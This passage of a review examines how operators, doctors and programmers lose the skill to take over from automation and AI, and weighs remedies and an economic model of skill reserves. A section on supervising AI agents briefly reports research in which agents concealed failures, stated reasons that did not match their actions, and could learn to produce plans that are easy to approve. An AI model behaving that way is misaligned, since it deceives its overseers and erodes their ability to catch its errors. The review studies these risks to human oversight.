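The steady rise in the last column comes partly from an assumption in the logistic model, which treats the groups as steps on a scale from one to four and gives every step the same effect. The Bayesian network allows results to rise and fall from group to group, but with about 22 people in each, it can also fit random variation. Neither column is good evidence that AI advice helped in the hardest fault, the one most like a serious takeover.

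Abbas and colleagues compared workload between the AI group and the on-screen group in 47 of the participants. People with the AI reported less workload but scored lower on two situation awareness questionnaires. Abbas and colleagues write in the abstract that awareness increased, but their results show the opposite. Eye-tracking showed that the AI group concentrated on the suggestion box. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report the same trade-off in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* and suggest that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance.

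That explanation is plausible but unproven. Within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely tended to have higher awareness, perhaps because the advice helped them understand the fault, or because people who understood the fault could see that the advice was right. Questionnaire answers also depend heavily on how people felt about the task. Freezing the simulator and asking participants which valves were open would have been a better test.

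The researchers did not remove the AI and then test participants on another fault. Such a test could have shown whether people who had relied on the suggestion box could handle a fault without it, although three sessions of 15 to 18 minutes would have been too short to cause skill decay. The experiment shows that AI advice can speed up recovery from simple faults, but it did not measure takeover readiness when the AI fails.

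Abbas and colleagues want software to predict when an operator is about to fail, then offer to automate the response. Amazu and colleagues' best model correctly classified about 90% of attempts as successes or failures, but it missed 22% of the failures. It also used whole-session figures, such as the total number of alarms, which are not available while there is still time to help. Even if the prediction worked early enough, the software would offer to take over the situations that operators most need to practice.

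### Colonoscopies without AI

Medicine has better evidence on what happens when experienced people work without an AI they are used to. In a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Doctors compare their performance by the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

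*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI detection. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

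The date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI, so they did not reserve it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections to the study. The before and after groups were made up of different patients, and the groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they may have been hurrying. With only 19 doctors, a few could have shifted the average. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

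The differences between patients are the most serious problem. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, and the drop remained, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. The unchanged secondary outcomes are a weaker objection, because advanced growths are relatively rare and a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in finding them.

Critics also cite an earlier trial in which similar AI did not improve detection, and argue that doctors have little reason to become dependent on AI that does not help. But a doctor can start to search less carefully because the AI is there, whether or not it helps.

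In a newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a different way. They followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. Across 5,013 examinations, they counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, and doctors can count them without waiting for a laboratory result.

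| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Some of that increase remained after the AI was removed, but most of the remainder disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The researchers had expected the AI to teach doctors to find more polyps on their own, but they found no lasting improvement or loss.

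This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less clearly than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval after the AI was removed still allows a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, which would also fit the Polish data. The less experienced doctors had many more months of colonoscopy practice by the last period and should have improved anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

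Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors work without AI again. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost the habit of searching for adenomas more than the skill of recognising them. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking it.

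Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in a control room, because someone who takes over from AI has to perform at once, without a few weeks to get back into the habit. This makes the Polish study closer to a takeover than the Norwegian one. But the Polish doctors knew before they started that they would have no AI that day, while an operator whose AI fails during a disturbance gets no warning.

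Another result adds to the doubt about lasting harm. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura's group followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it did not decline. But the doctors gained experience during those years, which again could have hidden a loss of skill.

### A year of AI-assisted radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy planning resembles working out how to recover a plant more than it resembles watching a screen. Specialists look for a pattern of radiation that destroys a tumour and spares the organs around it, and several different plans may be acceptable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI planning tool at a North American hospital system. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and seven dosimetrists, who do much of the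 detailed planning.

Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But within months, some staff were checking less. One dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

Ehsan and colleagues call this demonstrable deskilling, which goes beyond their evidence. The only test without AI was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists took longer to make a plan than they used to, and the paper gives no times from before they used AI. The researchers also discussed skill loss with participants throughout the year and worked with them to develop a programme to counter it, which probably made participants more alert to signs of it. Gillen's pilots overrated their own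 flying, but people who have spent months discussing skill loss could underrate their own skills.

The study is more convincing about how people lose practice. The dosimetrist stopped making alternative plans without being told to. The AI's first plan looked good enough, and the hospital's figures improved. Senior staff still worked out unusual cases themselves, while some less experienced colleagues trusted the AI even on those. If plant operators behave the same way, veterans would keep some practice on difficult faults, but newer operators would get little practice on any faults.

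### Learning a skill with AI

Newer operators may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this possibility with programmers. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a software library they did not know. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

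The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which people must also do when AI-written code fails. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked questions about the code it had written, did much better. The programmers chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the result fits Klostermann and colleagues' finding that people remember a task longer if they understand the logic of its steps.

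Participants worked with an unfamiliar tool for a single session and took the quiz immediately afterward, so the study measured how much they learned, not how fast they forgot it. But random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy or radiotherapy studies. Plants where trainees work with an AI adviser from their first day should take the result seriously.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. AI that marks polyps may also teach trainees in a way that AI that writes code does not, because they still steer the camera and see what the AI has marked.

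Margondai and colleagues compare these early studies with research on older tools. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, and an analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Both findings provide little evidence about takeover readiness. Students who use calculators still practice arithmetic regularly because schools teach it, and an operator with no cognitive impairment can forget how to start the backup pump.

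### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, so its supervisor has far more to check than a doctor looking at a marked spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. The agent produces plans, reasons and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people begin to approve without looking closely. Because they no longer do the underlying task, they lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad step.

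The paper adds a problem that conventional automation does not have. A temperature controller does not change when an operator fails to question it, but developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, the next version may become better at producing plans that are easy to approve, which would make the AI harder to supervise.

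The argument is coherent, but some steps are better supported than others. People have accepted wrong advice from computers in experiments, and programmers report approving too quickly. The evidence that supervising agents reduces skill comes mostly from self-reports and from studies of other kinds of AI, including the radiotherapy study. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility. No control-room study has followed agent supervisors for long enough to measure the effect.

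### How AI changes the takeover

AI can handle a wider variety of faults than older automation, so the faults it leaves to operators will be rarer and, on average, harder. Suppose that conventional automation at a plant leaves operators 30 faults a year, 26 easy and four hard. The operators fail on 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The plant then installs an AI that handles 25 of the easy faults without error.

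| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faults left to operators | 26 | 1 |
| Hard faults left to operators | 4 | 4 |
| Expected failures a year | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Failures per takeover | 4% | 16% |

In this invented example, the AI handles the easy faults and leaves the hard ones to operators. Operators then fail in a much larger share of their takeovers, although they are just as skilled as before and the plant is safer. Anyone who looked only at takeovers would wrongly conclude that the AI had damaged their skills. But if operators also lose practice that helped them with hard faults, the plant can become less safe. Once they fail on more than about a third of the hard faults, the plant has more failures than it did without the AI. The lumberjack effect is consistent with this, but nobody has measured how much practice on easy faults helps with hard ones in a real plant.

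Unlike a conventional controller, an AI can also explain its actions. An operator taking over could ask what the AI has tried and what the fault might be. In the cooling-pump example, a correct answer would save most of the seven minutes of diagnosis. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who found the AI easier to understand also tended to have higher situation awareness.

A wrong explanation could use up the same minutes and more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which an AI's stated reasons did not match what had driven its actions, and other work in which agents concealed failures. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Operators can check an explanation against an independent reading, but Casner's pilots often failed to cross-check even a doubtful altimeter. Operators need this habit more when an explanation is easy to believe.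 The formaldehyde AI was safer in this respect because its diagnosis came from a model of the plant that engineers could inspect.

Finally, AI may stay available during a crisis. Many older automated systems hand control back to people at that point, as the Air France autopilot did when its speed readings failed. An AI that recognised the bad readings might keep flying the plane, or at least help the pilots. It would still have to be useful in those conditions, and the formaldehyde AI gave no clear benefit even though it stayed on throughout the alarm flood.

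### Should AI handle the crisis too?

If AI keeps working in a crisis, perhaps it should manage the crisis too. An AI can train on thousands of simulated emergencies, and it does not lose those skills over a quiet year. It can also act within seconds, which people could not do in the last minute before the Iberian blackout. On this view, the worst design lets people's skills fade through years of automatic running and then requires them to take control in the plant's worst emergency.

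This argument is good when only the plant fails, provided that the AI handles emergencies that are new to it better than a practised crew does, which engineers can test in a full-scope simulator. Capable AI would extend Bainbridge's case for automatic protection to slower and more complicated events.

It does not cover crises that the AI causes or that disable it. Suppose an AI is out of action 1% of the time. If its failures are unrelated to the plant's, people will have to manage about one crisis in a hundred without it. But a power cut, a cyberattack or a set of false sensor readings can disrupt both at once. If one crisis in five also disables the AI, people will have to manage those crises alone, with less practice than they have today, even though the AI's average reliability would look the same as in the first case.

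Taking over from an AI would also be harder than taking over from a conventional controller. An operator who takes over a single failed loop has one valve in the wrong position to deal with, but when an AI fails halfway through an emergency, a dozen things in the plant have already changed. The only explanation for those changes may come from the AI that just failed. A second AI could take over instead, but it may make the same mistake if developers trained both on the same simulator.

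*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* disputes the claim that human oversight will become obsolete. It argues that nobody has yet shown AI to be dependable enough, and that some failure is unavoidable in any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. Better AI could overcome the first objection. The second will last longer, but it shows only that someone or something must be able to deal with a failure, not that an operator is the best choice.

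The skills operators need depend largely on whether the plant can reach a safe state without the AI. A chemical plant can often shut down through simple protective equipment that shares neither software nor sensors with the AI. Its operators would then only need to recognise that the AI is wrong, stop the plant and confirm that it has stopped. These skills are much easier to maintain than the ability to run every unit by hand, though the operators at Milford Haven show that deciding to shut down can be difficult too. A grid or an aircraft in flight has no such option. Letting AI handle crises there means that people have to take over less often, but the remaining takeovers are harder, and someone still has to be able to keep the power on or land the aircraft.

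## Trials of ways to keep operators ready

When automation fails on a power grid or in an aircraft, someone has to keep the system running, so companies need ways to keep people able to do it. Researchers have tried refresher training, regular manual operation, practice with unexpected events, more informative displays and automation that returns tasks to the operator. These remedies address different causes of bad takeovers. Most of the trials lasted hours or weeks, much less time than an operator may go without performing a task.

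### Refresher training

Refresher training is based on the assumption that people keep a skill in memory but find it harder to retrieve the longer they go without using it. A short session makes it easier to retrieve again. This would also explain why people relearn old skills faster than they first learned them.

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, tested refreshers on a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They published two experiments together in 2014. Each had 68 participants and compared two kinds of refresher with a control group that had none. Participants trained for about an hour on an 11-step start-up, the refresher groups had a 20-minute refresher a week later, and everyone took the final test a week after that (Kluge, 2016, in *Cognitive Readiness*).

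In the first experiment, one group practised the start-up again and another demonstrated it as a test. Both refreshers helped people keep the skill, though demonstrating it involved a higher mental workload. In the second, one group did symbolic rehearsal, going through the steps mentally or on paper without running the plant, and another took a test on the procedure. Both groups remembered the procedure but lost a moderate amount of skill at carrying it out. Operators could therefore do well on a written quiz and still struggle to start the plant.

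Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, followed this up with 240 engineering students and three versions of a longer start-up. In one version the steps always came in the same order, in another the last steps depended on a temperature, and in the third the students had to run two sequences at once. The practice group started the plant four times with the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The table shows the average litres of purified gas each group produced two weeks after training.

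| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| Skill test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |

On the fixed-order start-up, the practice group produced 329 litres in training and kept 63% of that output two weeks later. The group without a refresher fell from 337 litres to 83, keeping 25%. Part of each drop comes from comparing each student's best of four training runs with their first run two weeks later, but this affects every group in the same way.

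Practice was clearly better than the skill test when students had to run two sequences at once. The skill test's apparent lead in the middle column could easily be due to chance. Across all three versions, students who had practised made fewer mistakes than those who had taken the skill test. But they had also started the plant four times, compared with once for the skill-test group, so the result may reflect the amount of practice more than the type.

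Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they report that each method took about 30 minutes. Students practised in groups of four but took the skill test alone with the experimenter, so an instructor would need about two hours to test four people but only half an hour to run a practice session for them.

Even the practice groups made 26% to 35% of the possible mistakes in the final test, a week after their refresher. Operators with years of experience should do better, but Frank and Kluge caution that their results apply only to novices and to gaps of weeks.

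Even daily work at a console may not replace a refresher for tasks that come up once a year. In another experiment that Kluge describes, participants who had learned the start-up did two 20-minute sessions of routine plant operation before the final test. She concluded that normal operation alone did not keep them ready for the start-up.

Stress can also affect parts of the job that a production score does not measure. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested 76 students two weeks after training. Before the final start-up, some of them did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly assessors. These students produced as much gas as the others but did worse at checking a tank level during the start-up. Students who had received a refresher did better overall than those who had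 not. A refresher should probably include the monitoring that goes with a task, because an operator under pressure may complete the main steps and miss a change elsewhere.

The best evidence on professionals over several months comes from medicine. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of resuscitation training for staff who treat children, describes a Canadian trial by Lin and colleagues (2018). They randomly assigned 87 hospital staff to conventional training or to practice with feedback at least once a month. About 85% of the monthly group kept to the schedule. After three months, this group's chest compressions had improved in depth, speed and release, and the group still performed well after a year. The conventional group's compression depth did not improve, and its release got worse.

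This trial shows that monthly practice can maintain a skill for a year, but it doesn't show that one refresher lasts that long. Chest compressions are also a single short task that everyone performs in much the same way. If a control-room operator had 20 rare procedures to remember, and each needed half an hour of practice a month, practice would take ten hours a month per operator. Few companies would be willing to staff that, so most would have to limit monthly practice to the procedures that operators are most likely to forget and that leave the smallest time margin.

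Refresher training is harder to schedule for crews than for individuals. Klostermann and colleagues found no studies of refreshers for teams doing complex mental work. There is some evidence that brief individual practice helps a team maintain its performance, while brief team practice does less for individual skill. If this applies to control rooms, operators could do some of their practice alone at a desktop simulator, without waiting for the whole crew to be free.

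### Running the plant by hand

Manual running gives operators practice on the plant they will have to control and keeps them informed about its current state. An operator who has just spent an hour adjusting a column knows how it is responding that day. Manual running is therefore one of the few remedies that could help with both skill decay and the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, and some refineries switch off advanced process control for a week at a time. No published trial seems to have compared these schedules. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots, who flew more precisely if they had made more manual approaches or landings in the past month. These pilots were working professionals, but nobody assigned them to different amounts of practice.

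Strobhar, of the Center for Operator Performance, told Chemical Processing that switching off the software is "very expensive training". The rapid loss in the Lamar University study suggests that a plant would have to do it often.

The cost depends a lot on how a plant divides the manual time. Suppose the software earns a refinery $3 million a year, spread evenly, and the refinery runs 12-hour shifts.

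| Schedule | Share of time without the software | Longest stretch with it on | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week every quarter | 8% | 12 weeks | About $230,000 |
| One week in every three | 33% | 2 weeks | $1,000,000 |
| One hour in every shift | 8% | 11 hours, or longer if the hour varies | $250,000 |

An hour in every shift costs about as much as a week every quarter, but it gives each operator practice every working day. Operators on leave during the quarterly week would also miss that practice. An hour per shift would be better if that is long enough to practise anything useful, but on a slow column an operator might see the effects of only a few adjustments in that time. Switching the software off and on twice a day could also disturb the process and add to the cost.

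The larger problem is that on a steady afternoon operators would practise small corrections, a skill that probably fades slowly anyway. Kluge's result on routine work suggests that this would do little to prepare them for a start-up. A supervisor could schedule the hour for a planned change in the feed, which would teach more but also carry more risk. Supervisors can't safely cause a fault, such as a pump failure, on a running plant to test whether the operator notices it.

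The centre therefore planned to test simulators, better graphics for the control software, and short videos or questions sent to operators during their shifts. Videos would be the cheapest, but they may not be able to replace practice. In research that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, watching a good and a bad performance did not slow skill decay, though it helped people deal with new situations.

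### Practice with surprises

A crew that rehearses the same failure every year learns what to do once it knows the cause. Varied practice also makes the crew work out the cause. If the timing, conditions and type of failure keep changing, crew members can't repeat their last response and have to learn which signs matter.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared two ways of training 20 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew a light propeller aircraft that most of them did not know well. Each pilot practised 14 flights with an engine or rudder failure. For ten pilots, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and the side affected. Before each new pair of flights, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong. The other ten repeated the same failures in blocks and knew in advance what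 would go wrong.

All the pilots then faced a failure that they had not practised in that form. The right engine began to lose power during the takeoff run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to realise that if they slowed down to land, the thrust from the good engine could roll and turn the aircraft more than the controls could correct. They could avoid this by landing fast, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

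The pilots with varied practice understood the problem better and performed better. They had taken longer to identify failures in training sessions, so an instructor who looked only at those sessions might have concluded that varied practice was worse. This is an obstacle for companies, because a training manager can easily see how well a session went but not how well people will cope in two years.

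The benefit did not extend to every surprise. The two groups did not differ significantly in a separate test where the airspeed reading slowly became wrong, a fault unrelated to engines or rudders. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a later paper from Delft, notes that researchers still need to find training that helps with surprises unrelated to what was practiced.

The pilots also took the test in the same session as the training, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. The size of the benefit is uncertain too, because each group had only ten pilots. But these were working pilots, and the result fits the earlier finding by Casner's group that pilots handled familiar emergencies much worse when the emergencies were unexpected.

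Some trainers have looked for a method that would work in any emergency by teaching people to manage their shock. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) showed 38 airline pilots a video about such a method, then gave them a simulator scenario in which they could use it. Only seven used the method, and many pilots doubted that it suited the scenario or real flights. The pilots may have needed more than a video to learn it. People busy with an emergency may also be unlikely to remember an extra routine.

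Surprise training may not need extra simulator time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, worked with the airline KLM on a method for managing startle and trained 40 pilots to use it. They designed the training to fit the time and equipment of an ordinary recurrent session.

A control room instructor could apply the Delft approach to a loss of cooling. In one session the pump would fail, in another a valve would stick, and in a third the temperature sensor would be wrong while the cooling worked normally. Some sessions would contain no fault, so the crew could not assume there was one. The main burden would be the time the instructor spent preparing and checking the extra scenarios. The crew would learn to diagnose cooling problems, but the Delft results give little reason to expect them to handle an unrelated electrical fault any better.

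### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Better displays could reduce both the out-of-the-loop problem and automation surprises. In the cooling-pump example, a display of the valve's position, direction of movement and remaining travel could have alerted an operator well before the alarm.

Researchers call this automation transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that engineers use the term in two opposite senses. In research on operators, it usually means people can see what the automation is doing and why, but in computer networking it means the technology works so smoothly that people do not notice it. A manager who asks a supplier for "transparent automation" could therefore get a system of either kind.

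Skraaning and his co-authors wrote the report for Idaho National Laboratory, building on earlier work at Halden. They use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the second meaning. One of its automatic functions could push the aircraft's nose down, and the designers intended it to work unnoticed. That function played a central part in two fatal crashes. Hiding automation can spare operators a distraction while it works, but when it fails they may not know what is causing the problem.

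The evidence that visible automation improves takeovers is still weak. The best-known design model comes from US military research and adds information in levels, from what the automation is doing to why it is doing it and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model, all on military tasks. Extra information only sometimes improved performance and trust. Of the experiments that reported on situation awareness, one found some improvement and another found none.

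Skraaning and colleagues call the improvement small but report an effect size of 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 would mean that the display explained all the variation in awareness. That would be a huge effect, so they probably misplaced a decimal point and meant 0.06 to 0.07. They concluded that it was too early to accept the model as validated. Part of the problem is that different teams show different information for the same level of transparency, so a poor result may be due to a poor display rather than to the idea of transparency.

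These experiments also leave open how much a nuclear operator needs to know. Idaho researchers have been developing software that helps operators monitor the plant, diagnose faults and choose a response. Showing all of the software's reasoning could slow down an operator who has only a few minutes, but with only a recommendation, the operator would have no basis for rejecting it. How much the software should show probably depends on how long the operator has to respond, which a designer can estimate for each type of fault.

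Extra information can also add to the clutter that Nordic and Dutch grid operators complained about. At refineries, Strobhar says, suppliers tend to design advanced process control graphics for engineers rather than operators. Redesigning those graphics might be a better first step than adding another screen.

Software that directs an operator's eyes to the next control addresses a different problem, forgotten procedures. Kluge, Greve and colleagues (2014) tested two versions with 46 people in *Exploring the Usefulness of Two Variants of Gaze-Guiding-Based Dynamic Job Aid*, after three weeks and after six months without using the start-up procedure. Six months is much closer to the gaps operators have in real work than the two weeks used in the refresher experiments. The underlying skill still fades, so operators come to depend on the cues, which work only for procedures the designer knew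 about and only while the display is working.

### Automation that hands tasks back

Adaptive automation changes how much of the work it does during a shift. At a refinery, for example, the software might take over control of several tank levels while the operator is busy with a disturbance, then hand it back when the shift is quiet so that the operator stays involved in the process.

In *Adaptive Automation* (2020), O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, consulted experts and visited a nuclear plant designer that was developing adaptive systems. They found that these systems generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. A smaller amount of research suggested that the systems also helped people recognise failures and recover from them. O'Hara and Higgins thought the field still needed operational systems, among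 other things.

These benefits concern awareness more than long-term skill. Parasuraman and colleagues tested ten-minute cycles of automation in 1992. The cycles did no harm, but the experiment was far too brief to show whether regular handovers would preserve an operator's skills for years.

In the adaptive automation systems O'Hara and Higgins describe, tasks usually shift between operator and software in response to high workload or poor performance, rather than at fixed intervals. Using poor performance as a trigger is reasonable for keeping the plant safe today, but it can make operators less ready to take over. Suppose one operator controls the tank levels well and another struggles. If the software steps in whenever the second operator makes a mistake, that operator will have had less practice after a year, despite needing more. The plant could correct this by recording each intervention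 and using the record to choose that operator's simulator exercises.

Using high workload as the trigger for automation raises a similar problem. If the software takes over whenever several things happen at once, the operator practises each task at quiet times but never together. Practice helped Frank and Kluge's students most clearly when they had to run two sequences at once, which this trigger would stop operators from doing.

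Whenever the software hands back a task, the operator has to make a small takeover. An operator who does not notice that the software has returned control of a tank level may leave nobody controlling it, much as pilots can miss an autopilot's change of mode. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems worked better when they followed the etiquette of a human crew. A good colleague would not hand over a task while the other person was on the phone, and would wait for an answer before giving up control. Designers had little detailed guidance on how to build this etiquette into a control room.

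### Choosing a remedy

Plant managers first need to know why their operators would struggle. More practice is a poor remedy when the display doesn't show a valve's position, and operators who don't know how to start up a column won't learn it from a better display.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Strongest evidence described here | Evidence on professionals over months |
|---|---|---|---|
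| Refresher practice | Lost skill | Randomised trials with students and hospital staff | Yes, for monthly resuscitation practice, but not for plant procedures |
| Manual running | Lost skill and lost awareness | Comparisons of working pilots | Yes, but without random assignment |
| Varied, unannounced failures | Weak diagnosis | One experiment with 20 pilots | No, the test came in the same session |
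| Displays of what the automation is doing | Lost awareness and automation surprises | Mixed results on military tasks | None found |
| Adaptive automation | Lost awareness | O'Hara and Higgins's review | None found |

Refresher practice has the best evidence for preserving a skill, and companies can use it for emergencies too dangerous to stage on a real plant. Running the plant manually is worth adding where it is safe, especially for newer operators who have done little of it. Neither would have helped much with the false valve reading at Milford Haven, where the operators needed better information and practice in questioning it.

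Companies that already train crews in a full-scope simulator could probably improve their training most cheaply by changing the exercises without adding hours. They could replace some of the familiar failures with varied ones, let the crew work out what has gone wrong, and return to the same skill six months later in a different scenario. If they recorded the results, they would also begin to gather the missing evidence on how experienced operators perform after months without practice.

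## How much skill to keep: models and rules

Every remedy researchers have tried takes time or reduces output, so companies have to decide how much operator skill is worth keeping. Economists have begun to model that decision, and their models suggest that even a careful company may let skill run low. In some industries, regulators have limited companies' choice by requiring a minimum amount of practice.

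### Skill as a stock

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat skill as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. Some of it drains away in each period, and practice and training top it up:

skill next period = (share that survives × skill now) + new practice and training

Their example is a team that looks for software errors alongside an automatic checker. Operators who look for faults alongside diagnostic software are in much the same position. In both cases, the people and the software each contribute evidence, and the people have to manage alone when the software fails.

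The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence, which Gan and Gan measure with signal detection theory, a standard account of how well someone can tell a faulty case from a sound one. If the team raises a false alarm on 5% of sound cases, then:

share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + team's skill + checker's evidence) − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. The 0.25 is the evidence that people without special training would have.

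The better the checker, the less an extra unit of skill adds while the checker works. Suppose more practice would raise a team's skill from 2 to 3. The formula gives these results:

| Automatic checker | Errors caught with skill of 2 | With skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| Less informative | 68% | 76% | 7.5 points |
| More informative | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

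With the more informative checker, the extra practice helps operators catch about one more error in 800. The practice costs as much as before, so the organisation pays for less of it.

Gan and Gan calculated how much skill three organisations would keep if each minimised its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results when the checker fails after a long period of uninterrupted operation. "Practice kept" is the share of routine work that people still do themselves to stay in practice.

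| Automatic checker | Practice kept | Skill | Caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, the team catches 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the team with the weakest checker. The gap shrinks quickly because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, but not soon enough to help an operator who is already taking over.

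This can happen without anyone being careless. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But the first organisation's misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% of errors.

A regulator might still object to that, and could require every organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the illustration, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Organisations that do not pay for all the damage they cause are further from the standard. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors at the start of a failure.

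Teams can also catch more errors during a failure, without keeping more skill, by accepting more false alarms. If the team with the best checker treated 20% of sound cases as suspect instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start. A plant could do something similar by reducing output or seeking a second opinion more readily whenever its diagnostic software is down.

### What Gan and Gan proved

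Gan and Gan proved the direction of the main effect but not its size. In a version of the model with one decision and one later period, a better checker never leads an organisation to add more skill, and leads it to add less if it was adding any. They also proved that a better checker never reduces the extra cost of meeting a minimum standard.

Both proofs depend on skill and the checker being substitutes, meaning that a better checker makes extra skill less useful while the checker is working. In their model, this holds if the team's false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or if the checker would catch at least half of the errors with only untrained people beside it. It could fail in a real control room, because some software gives experts more to work with, and improving such software could make skill more valuable.

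The percentages in the table come from a computer solution with numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They assumed that skill shrinks by 15% per period, the checker is down 20% of the time, and a failure lasts about eight periods on average. Few plants would tolerate control software that was down that often. Rarer failures would give the organisation even less reason to keep skill in reserve, so more realistic numbers could make the result worse.

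The model covers whether people detect a fault, but it also leaves out much of a takeover, including how long detection takes, situation awareness and coordination within a crew. The best evidence Gan and Gan cite for the effect itself is the fall in Polish doctors' detection without AI, which has several possible explanations. They propose a stronger test in which teams would receive a checker in random order and researchers would repeatedly test how well each team detects errors without it.

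### A reserve that lasts until training counts

Gan and Gan calculate how much skill a company would need to last until retraining takes effect, if it planned to retrain people after the automation failed. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill per period, and training that starts at the failure takes effect four periods later. Existing skill must therefore be enough for the moment of failure and the next three periods.

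| Time | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A team that starts with exactly the required skill falls short after one period. To last until the training counts, it needs:

starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

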